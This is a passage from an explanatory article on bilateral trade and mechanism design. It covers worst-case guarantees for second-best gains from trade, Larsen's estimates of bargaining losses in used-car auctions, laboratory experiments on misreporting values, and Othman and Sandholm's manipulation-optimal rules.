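Only trades between the two lumps, a $0 seller and a $100 buyer, bring in money, and the designer spends it on the trades that add the most gains per dollar. The second-best rule allows a trade if the seller's value is $0 and the buyer's is at least about $26, or if the buyer's value is $100 and the seller's is at most about $74. It blocks every other trade, including one between a $10 seller and a $90 buyer. The average gain is $1.94, which is 71% of the first-best gain of $2.74.

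The full family has two parameters. The buyer's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least b with probability

(c/(c + (1 + 1/λ)b))^(λ/(1+λ)),

and the seller's value is again the mirror image. The case above has λ = 1 and c = 0.02. A smaller c makes the lumps rarer. As c goes to zero, λ also becomes the price of the budget in the second best, and the loss follows from some simple accounting. Count the gains from trades between the two lumps as 1.

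1. These trades also bring 1 into the budget.
2. Trades with only one side in its lump could add gains of 2λ, and each unit of gain uses up 1/λ of the budget.
3. The budget of 1 therefore pays for gains of λ, which is half of the 2λ available. The second best is 1 + λ.
4. The first best is 1 + 2λ plus the gains from trades with neither side in its lump, which add less than 1.

The ratio therefore approaches one half as λ grows. The exact limit for each λ is

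½ × Γ(1 + 2/(1 + λ)) / Γ(1 + 1/(1 + λ))²,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is 63.7% for λ = 1, 53.9% for λ = 3 and 50.6% for λ = 10. It is also the share that Bei and colleagues' shrinking argument guarantees for each λ, so their shares can't be improved either.

The ratio goes to one half only if the lumps become rare before λ grows. A trade with a gain of x and one side in its lump uses c + x/λ of the budget. If λ grows first, every such trade uses about c of the budget, however large its gain. The designer can then fund the trades with the largest gains and block only those with gains below about c, so the ratio goes to 1 as c shrinks.

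### The worst case for total welfare

The priors that are worst for the gains from trade hardly affect total welfare. In the case above, the second best loses 80 cents on average, but the seller's value alone averages about $82, so the loss is under 1% of welfare. Welfare can fall by a large percentage only if the gains from trade are large compared with the seller's value.

Liu and colleagues showed that the lowest possible share of first-best welfare, 88.8%, also comes from power-law priors with lumps. On a scale from $0 to $100, 65% of sellers have a value of $0 and 33% of buyers have a value of $100. The second-best rule always allows trade when both sides are in their lumps, 67% of the time when only one is, and never when neither is. The good is worth about $16 to the seller on average. Trade adds $37 under the first best and $31 under the second best, so the second best achieves 84%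 of the gains.

Liu and colleagues reduced the problem to a search over three numbers: the sizes of the two lumps and the steepness of the power law. They have no closed formula for the minimum, so they used a computer to divide the possible values of the three numbers into 167,505 boxes and confirm, with rigorous bounds on rounding errors, that the share is never lower than 88.8%.

### Better guarantees for better-behaved values

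The worst priors for the gains are unusual, because a few buyers have values far above the rest. A common condition in auction theory excludes such priors. If the buyer's value is below x with probability G(x), and g(x) is the density, the hazard rate at x is

g(x)/(1 − G(x)).

The hazard rate at x is the rate at which buyers drop out as the price rises past x, as a share of those still willing to pay x. It is monotone if it never falls as x rises. When values are evenly spread from $0 to $100, raising the price by $1 drives away one in 50 of the remaining buyers at $50 and one in ten at $90, so the condition holds. It also holds for the exponential buyer above, whose hazard rate is constant. It fails for the buyer whose value is at least $b with probability 1/√(1 + b), because a $1 increase drives away about one in eight of the remaining buyers at $3 but only about one in 180 at $90.

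*From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) proved that the second best achieves at least 72.5% of the first-best gains when buyers' priors have monotone hazard rates and sellers' priors are arbitrary, and that this bound is exact. The exponential example above achieves 2/e, about one percentage point above this worst case. *Improved Approximation to First-Best Gains-from-Trade* had proved the best earlier guarantee, 1/(e − 1) or 58.2%, for a mechanism in which the seller names the price. For total welfare, the guarantee under the same condition is 91.1%.

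Limiting the number of possible values also raises the guarantee. If the buyer and the seller each have two possible values, the second best achieves at least 8/9 of the first-best gains. If the buyer has two and the seller three, it achieves at least 27/32, the same share as in the bicycle example with evenly spread values. If the buyer has two and the seller any finite number, it achieves at least 4/5.

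Myerson's example has two values on each side and loses 5% of the first-best gain. Suppose instead that the eager types, the $0 seller and the $100 buyer, each occur one time in ten, while the reluctant buyer values the object at $2.50 and the reluctant seller at $97.50. The second-best plan lets an eager and a reluctant trader trade two-thirds of the time. The average gain is $1.30, or 90% of the first-best $1.45. As the eager types become rarer and the gain from trading with a reluctant partner shrinks in proportion, this share approaches 8/9.

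### Many buyers and sellers

In a matching market there are several buyers and sellers, and the designer knows which buyers can trade with which sellers. The market may also have other limits, such as a cap on the number of trades, as long as removing a trade from a permitted set always leaves a permitted set. Bei and colleagues proved that the second best achieves at least half of the first-best gains in every such market. The guarantee cannot be higher, because a market may consist of a single buyer and seller, and half is the worst case there.

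Liu, Qin and Wang showed more generally that any share the second best guarantees for one buyer and one seller also holds in matching markets. Their proof considers one pair at a time and fixes everyone else's reports. The first best then lets the pair trade whenever the seller's value is below a limit that rises with the buyer's value. For each limit, the proof uses a rule for one buyer and one seller with the least trade that still meets the required share. Under these rules, a higher limit never means less trade, so they can be combined without giving anyone a new reason to lie.

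The 72.5% guarantee for monotone hazard rates, the 88.8% figure for total welfare, and the figures for few possible values also carry over. Liu and colleagues proved the 91.1% figure only for markets with no further limits on which trades can happen together. With such limits, the exact figure is still unknown.

### Fixed prices and offers with a reserve

In 2016 Blumrosen and Dobzinski showed that the best fixed price always achieves at least 63.2% of first-best welfare. Ten years later, *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* and a paper by Jiang, Gao and Cai independently found that the exact worst case is 73.8%.

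In the worst case, the first-best gains are about 2.6 times the seller's average value, and the best fixed price achieves 64% of them. If the good is worth $10 to the seller on average, the first best adds $26 and the best fixed price adds about $16.60. In 2023 Liu, Ren and Wang showed that a designer who sets the price knowing only the buyer's prior can guarantee as large a share of welfare as one who knows both priors.

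Shahar Dobzinski and Ariel Shaulker showed in June 2026 that letting the buyer make an offer, subject to a reserve price, guarantees 74.6% of welfare. This is slightly better than any guarantee for fixed prices, but the buyer's best offer depends on what he believes about the seller.

| Mechanism | Guaranteed share of first-best gains | Guaranteed share of first-best welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Second best, any priors | 50% | 88.8% |
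| Second best, buyers with monotone hazard rates | 72.5% | 91.1% |
| Buyer's offer with a reserve price | | at least 74.6% |
| Best fixed price | none | 73.8% |

### What the figures assume

All the second-best figures assume that the designer knows the priors and that types are independent. When types are correlated, bets on the other person's report can often recover the first best, but Liu and colleagues' proofs do not cover that case. Independent priors are a special case of correlated ones, so a guarantee covering both could not exceed one half.

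Each person's type must also be a single number. In a matching market, this means that a buyer has the same value for every good he could buy. If one buyer has a separate private value for each seller's good, Bei and colleagues' theorem implies that a mechanism published in 2021 achieves at least a quarter of the first-best gains. The previous guarantee was about 16%. They did not show that a quarter is the best possible.

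The figures also depend on how strict the honesty and participation requirements are. Telling the truth only has to be each person's best choice on average, and each person decides whether to take part knowing only their own type. Payments can go in either direction, even without a trade.

The guarantee might be lower if nobody may ever lose money, or if money may change hands only when there is a trade. Liu and colleagues leave both cases open. The random-proposer mechanism meets both requirements, because the buyer and seller trade only at a price both accept, and it guarantees 36.8% of the first-best gains. The best guarantee under either requirement is therefore between 36.8% and 50%.

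## What people and markets do: measured losses and actual misreporting (1989 to 2026)

The second best always secures at least half of the first-best gains from trade, but theorists chose the priors behind that figure to make the loss as large as possible. To measure the loss in a real market, an economist has to estimate values that buyers and sellers keep to themselves. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen 2020) was the first attempt to do this for bargaining in which both sides have private information, using about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars.

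### Haggling over used cars

American used-car dealers get much of their stock from wholesale auctions, which handle about 15 million cars a year. Each attempt to sell a car goes as follows:

1. The seller sets a secret reserve price.
2. An auctioneer raises the price until only one dealer is still bidding.
3. If the price has reached the reserve, that dealer gets the car.
4. If it hasn't, the dealer can walk away or bargain, with the auction price as his first offer. The auction house phones the seller, who can accept, give up or name a higher price. It then phones the dealer with the new price, and so on until someone accepts or gives up.

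For cars sold by other dealers, three-quarters of the attempts ended with the seller's first answer. One buyer and seller bargained for ten rounds and settled on $13,600 after an auction price of $11,000.

The records, from six auction houses between 2007 and 2010, include the reserve prices and the offers made by phone. Larsen got around two problems. The records don't show how much any buyer or seller valued the item, and no theory predicts which equilibrium people play in this kind of bargaining.

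Larsen estimated the distribution of buyers' values from the final auction prices and the likely number of bidders, after adjusting for differences between the cars. This works because a bidder does best to stay in until the price reaches their value, so the auction stops at the second-highest bidder's value.

He used sellers' answers to the first offer to set limits on how they valued their cars. A seller who accepts $6,000 values the car at no more than that, and one who gives up values it at no less. A seller who names a higher price could value it at more or less than $6,000. The share of sellers who accept an offer is therefore the smallest possible share with values below it, and the share who either accept or name a higher price is the largest. When the auction price was $1,000 less than the car's features would predict, these limits were 56% and 80%.

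Finally, Larsen needed to know which pairs of sellers and dealers trade. Sellers with higher values set higher reserves, so he could rank sellers' values by their reserves. From how often a sale followed each combination of reserve and auction price, he worked out how high the dealer's value had to be for a sale. By the revelation principle, this rule is the truthful equivalent of the actual bargaining, whatever equilibrium the traders were playing, so he could compare it with the first and second best.

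The figures below are for cars sold by dealers. They are ranges because Larsen could only put limits on the sellers' values.

| Rule | Average gain per negotiation | How often they trade |
|---|---|---|
| First best | $2,442 to $5,045 | 82% to 87% |
| Second best | $2,397 to $5,029 | 70% to 83% |
| Seller makes a final offer | $2,344 to $4,999 | 63% to 80% |
| Buyer makes a final offer | $1,776 to $4,332 | 27% to 61% |
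| Actual bargaining | $1,993 to $3,933 | 65% |

Private information alone causes very little loss here. The second best falls short of the first best by $9 to $59, which is under 2.5% of the gains, compared with 16% in the bicycle example with evenly spread values. The actual bargaining falls short by $422 to $1,139, or 17% to 23%. For cars sold by banks, rental companies and other large owners, the loss is 12% to 20%.

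The second best does so well because the two sides' values overlap little. At least 80% of sellers value their car at less than a typical dealer does, so most negotiations could produce large gains, and the trades the second-best rule blocks are worth little. In practice, 35% of negotiations failed. In about half to two-thirds of those failures, the dealer valued the car more than the seller.

Larsen gives three possible reasons for the shortfall. The traders may be playing one of the worse equilibria. Alternating-offer bargaining may be wasteful even in its best equilibrium. Or the second best may be too demanding a standard, because its rules depend on a prior that the designer and the traders would all have to know.

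The third reason can't be the whole explanation, because a final offer from the seller requires no knowledge from the designer and would achieve nearly all of the second-best gains. But it would cut the dealers' average gain from over $820 to between $474 and $649. Larsen points out that an auction house, which earns most of its revenue from fees on completed sales, may want rules that attract both sides.

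*Intermediaries in Bargaining*, by Larsen, Lu and Zhang, compares the employees who relay offers in tens of thousands of phone negotiations. The best were 22% more likely to close a deal than the worst, because they helped the two sides agree faster rather than pushing people who disagreed to carry on.

Larsen's estimates assume that the dealer's and the seller's values for a car are independent once everything that all the traders can see about it is accounted for. If sellers knew about hidden faults, as in Akerlof's example, the loss from private information could be much larger. Larsen thinks this effect is small because the sellers never drove the cars themselves and the auction houses require them to disclose information. He also treats each attempt to sell a car separately. An unsold car can be offered again, so a failed negotiation may lose less than the full gain from trade.

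The auction also reduces the loss by matching the seller with the dealer who values the car most. Larsen estimated that bargaining with a randomly chosen dealer instead would lose 39% to 45% of the possible gains. Even then, the second best would come close to the first best.

A count of failed negotiations can't replace this kind of estimate. On eBay's German site, 44% of bargaining sessions ended in a sale, according to Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023). Without knowing the buyers' and sellers' values, nobody can tell how many of the other 56% should have. Larsen knew of no other field estimate with private information on both sides. The closest was by Attila Ambrus and colleagues, who estimated a 14% loss in pirates' ransom negotiations using a model in which only one side has private information.

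### The same sale in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher assigns the values and so knows the first best exactly. *An Experiment on Partnership Protocols for Bilateral Trade with Incomplete Information* (Sopher and Sopher, 2012) used the bicycle sale with values spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers and sellers named prices in a double auction, with a new random partner each round, and kept what they earned.

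Buyers and sellers captured 73% of the possible gains. The linear equilibrium, which is also the second best, would capture 84%, and a fixed price of 50 would capture 75%. Among pairs with something to gain, the average bid was 48.6 and the average ask was 53.0. In the linear equilibrium these averages would be about 53 and 47, so people misstated their values by more than the theory predicts.

Other groups could exchange typed messages first, or could join a partnership that Adam and Ehud Kalai had proposed. If both traders join, they report their values, trade whenever there is a gain, and split the gain equally. The partnership works only because both true values become public afterwards, so a trader can't profit from lying.

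| What traders could do | Before learning their values | After learning their values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81% | 70% |
| Join a partnership | 87% | 82% |
| Chat and join a partnership | 90% | 84% |

The timing of the chat matters, as theory suggests. People who don't yet know their value have no reason to hold out for terms that favor one possible value over another. When the chat came after people had learned their values, the average bid fell to 43.4 and the average ask rose to 60.6. Joining was voluntary, and only about 55% of pairs joined. These results are preliminary, and each version had a single session of 14 to 20 people, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

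### Talk that beats the second best

Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit applies to every way of bargaining, including a conversation followed by a double auction. If values are evenly spread, no amount of talk should let a buyer and seller who privately know their own values get more than 84% of the possible gains from trade.

In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002), pairs of buyers and sellers who communicated before naming their prices did better than any equilibrium allows, especially when they spoke face to face. *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman) compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication, and also found that communication helps people do better than theory predicts.

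Valley and colleagues attributed the improvement to "dyadic strategies", in which the buyer and seller agree on a single price that reflects both their values and then both name it. Suppose a buyer who values the bicycle at $90 and a seller who values it at $40 tell each other so and agree on $65. Each could have gained by lying. If the buyer had claimed $60, they would probably have agreed on $50, and he would have gained another $15.

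The theory wrongly assumed that people take every profitable opportunity to lie. When they could not communicate, about 10% of the participants in that experiment named exactly their own value. Saran's *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* showed that a small share of such people can be enough to explain the results. In the model, a few traders always reveal their values and say that they are keen to trade. The others then have a reason to be less tough when they talk, because toughness could lose them a favourable deal with an honest partner.

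Max Bazerman and colleagues suggested other explanations in 1998. People may care about what the other side earns, or they may be unable to imitate another type convincingly. In the second case, the traders resemble the seller who can't claim an $80 offer she doesn't have, and the first best may again be possible.

Honest people don't always help, however. Possajennikov and Saran (2023), in *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players*, tested a double auction in which theory predicts that they do harm. The seller values the object at 10 or 70 and the buyer at 30 or 90, with equal probabilities. The auction has a fully efficient equilibrium in which a seller with value 10 and a buyer with value 30 both name a price of 30, while a seller with value 70 and a buyer with value 90 both name 70. But the buyer with value 30 gains nothing from trading at 30, so if some sellers honestly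 ask for 10, she does better to bid less than 30, and the efficient equilibrium disappears.

The experiment had 272 participants, who each played 40 rounds. In some sessions, each person had a one-in-four chance of facing a computer that named its true value. People didn't bargain any harder in these sessions, so the predicted harm didn't appear. But even without the computers, they weren't playing the efficient equilibrium. A seller with a value of 10 and a buyer with a value of 90 traded 85% of the time, and the two pairs with a gain of 20 traded 55% and 44% of the time. If all four combinations of seller and buyer values are equally common, people captured about 73% of the possible gains, although there was an equilibrium that captured all of them.

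In some sessions, people were asked to report their value instead of naming a price, with the rules otherwise the same. More people told the truth in these sessions, but the gains were no higher. In an earlier version of the work, *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2018), some pairs could also talk face to face. This raised the gains, but not to 100%, because some people still misstated their values and a few of these pairs deadlocked.

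These results cast doubt on the reason for the double auction's success in earlier experiments. With evenly spread values, people in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* captured a large share of the gains and bid much as in the linear equilibrium. Possajennikov and Saran point out that people who never think about equilibrium could produce the same bids:

1. Suppose some buyers assume that the seller's ask is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Their best bid is two-thirds of their value. Sellers who reason in the same way ask for two-thirds of their value plus $33.33.
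2. Other buyers think one step further and expect to face such a seller. Their best bid is two-thirds of their value plus $11.11.
3. If a quarter of buyers are of the first kind and the rest of the second, the average bid is two-thirds of the value plus $8.33. That is exactly the bid in the linear equilibrium.

When values are not evenly spread, simple reasoning of this kind may not lead people to the best equilibrium. Laboratory results for evenly spread values are therefore a poor guide to how close other markets will come to their second best.

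### When honesty is the best choice and people still lie

In an ordinary double auction, people have a reason to misstate their values. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, removed that reason with a subsidy. When a trade took place, the buyer paid the seller's ask, the seller received the buyer's bid, and the experimenters paid the difference. This is the simplest Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule for a sale, and it makes honesty a best choice whatever the other person does.

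Forty students played 50 rounds each, with sellers' values between 0 and 100 and buyers' values between 0 and 200. Only 31% of the buyers' bids and 22% of the sellers' asks were exactly truthful. Another 45% of bids were more than five units below the buyer's true value, and 41% of asks were more than five units above the seller's, as in ordinary haggling. Four sellers lost substantial amounts of money this way, although the instructions had told them that their ask couldn't change what they earned from a trade.

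The figure for buyers overstates how poorly they bid. No seller's value exceeded 100, so a buyer with a value of 170 lost almost nothing by bidding 120. Some of these buyers deliberately bid only about 100, which cost them nothing and reduced the seller's earnings. Sellers, however, had nothing to gain by asking more than their value and could lose profitable trades.

Confusion explains some of the lying. In 2004 James Parco and Amnon Rapoport had run the same experiment with instructions that described the subsidy as a separate bonus and gave a formula for it. Few people would have seen from the formula that honesty was best. Parco and Murphy kept the values and the pairings and changed only the explanation.

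| Version | Share of the possible gains from trade |
|---|---|
| Double auction without a subsidy | 86% |
| Subsidy described as a separate bonus | 90% |
| Subsidy built into a simple formula | 94% |
| Everyone honest | 100% |

People also learned as they played, but slowly. A seller with a value of 20 asked for about 43 on average in the first 25 rounds and about 35 in the last 25.

Parco and Murphy suggest that people may have a built-in tendency to bargain strategically, even when it hurts them. Shading a bid is good practice in most real negotiations, and their participants seem to have kept doing it in a game where honesty was optimal. A designer who assumes that people will be honest because it is optimal may pay for the incentives without getting the full benefit. In the two subsidised versions, bonuses made up between 20% and 41% of participants' earnings.

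The same rule gave traders a way to cheat together. If the buyer always bids 200 and the seller always asks for 0, they trade every time and the subsidy more than covers any loss. Green and Laffont had worried about this kind of agreement. The students couldn't talk to each other, and only a few seem to have tried it. Almost all the students would have earned less by bidding this way, given how the others played.

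People also misreport in second-price auctions, but in the other direction. In laboratory experiments, bidders commonly bid more than their value. They also bid above their costs when the lowest bid wins a contract. A desire to win might explain the first result, but it would lead people to bid below their costs in the second case. No single correction to the theory would predict people's mistakes in all these settings.

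### Rules that gain from people's mistakes

Under the revelation principle, a rule that rewards lying is interchangeable with its truthful equivalent, but this holds only if people find and use their best lies. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2004 that when they don't, the rule that rewards lying can be strictly better.

Othman and Sandholm's *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability* restates an example in which a company chooses a team for a manager. The team may or may not include people who are friends with each other. The manager may want friends on the team, want none, or have no preference. Any manager gets a utility of 1 from a team without friends, and a manager who has a preference gets another 3 if the company respects it. The head of personnel gets 2 if the team includes friends.

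Under the best truthful rule, the team includes friends only if the manager asks for them. A manager with no preference gets a team without friends, and total welfare is 1. A team with friends would raise welfare to 2, but a truthful rule can't require one, because the manager would claim to want no friends.

Now suppose that the team includes friends unless the manager asks for none. A manager with no preference does best by claiming to want none. If he does, welfare is 1, as before, so the company loses nothing. If he reports honestly or makes any other mistake, the team includes friends and welfare rises to 2.

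Conitzer and Sandholm made the lie hard to carry out. To get a team in which no two people are friends, the manager has to name one of the required size. In a large company, finding such a team can be too hard even for a computer.

Othman and Sandholm call a rule manipulation-optimal if it matches the best truthful rule when everyone lies perfectly and beats it whenever anyone fails to. They proved that such a rule can give each agent at most one type with a reason to lie, unless the different types' best lies always lead to the same outcome. Suppose an agent has two such types, whose best lies are A and B, and consider what each lie does for everyone else:

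1. If the first type mistakenly reports B instead of A, he gains nothing by it. Welfare can rise only if the others are better off under B than under A.
2. If the second type mistakenly reports A instead of B, the same reasoning shows that the others must be better off under A than under B.
3. Both can't be true, so at least one of these mistakes fails to raise welfare.

This rules out most of the mechanisms that people use. In the double auction for the bicycle, buyers with values of $50 and $90 both have a reason to bid below their values, but their best bids differ. If the $90 buyer mistakenly bids about $42, as the $50 buyer would, he misses many good trades and the gains fall. The students who overstated their toughness in Sopher and Sopher's experiment made mistakes that reduced the gains in this way.

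Even when only one type has a reason to lie, manipulation-optimal rules don't exist for some goals. If only one person has anything to report and the goal is that person's own welfare, no mistake can help, because failing to find the best lie only makes them worse off. The company's rule avoids this problem because its goal also includes the head of personnel's welfare. Manipulation-optimal rules for total welfare exist when several agents report, but Othman and Sandholm proved that none of them both treats identical agents alike and gives each agent a best report whatever the others do. If identical agents of one type would all be better off when they fail to lie, a truthful rule could give them the better outcome whenever they all report that type. A manipulation-optimal rule with both properties becomes possible if the designer also values some outcomes for their own sake.

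The theory also assumes that agents with nothing to gain from lying tell the truth. Othman and Sandholm suggest that the designer could publish a list of the types for which honesty is best, or that programmers could build honesty into software that acts for people. Parco and Murphy's participants had been told that honesty was best for them and often lied anyway. In the company, if a manager who wants no friends on the team mistakenly says that he has no preference, the rule gives him a team with friends, and welfare falls from 4 to 2. Under the truthful rule, the same mistake would do no harm.
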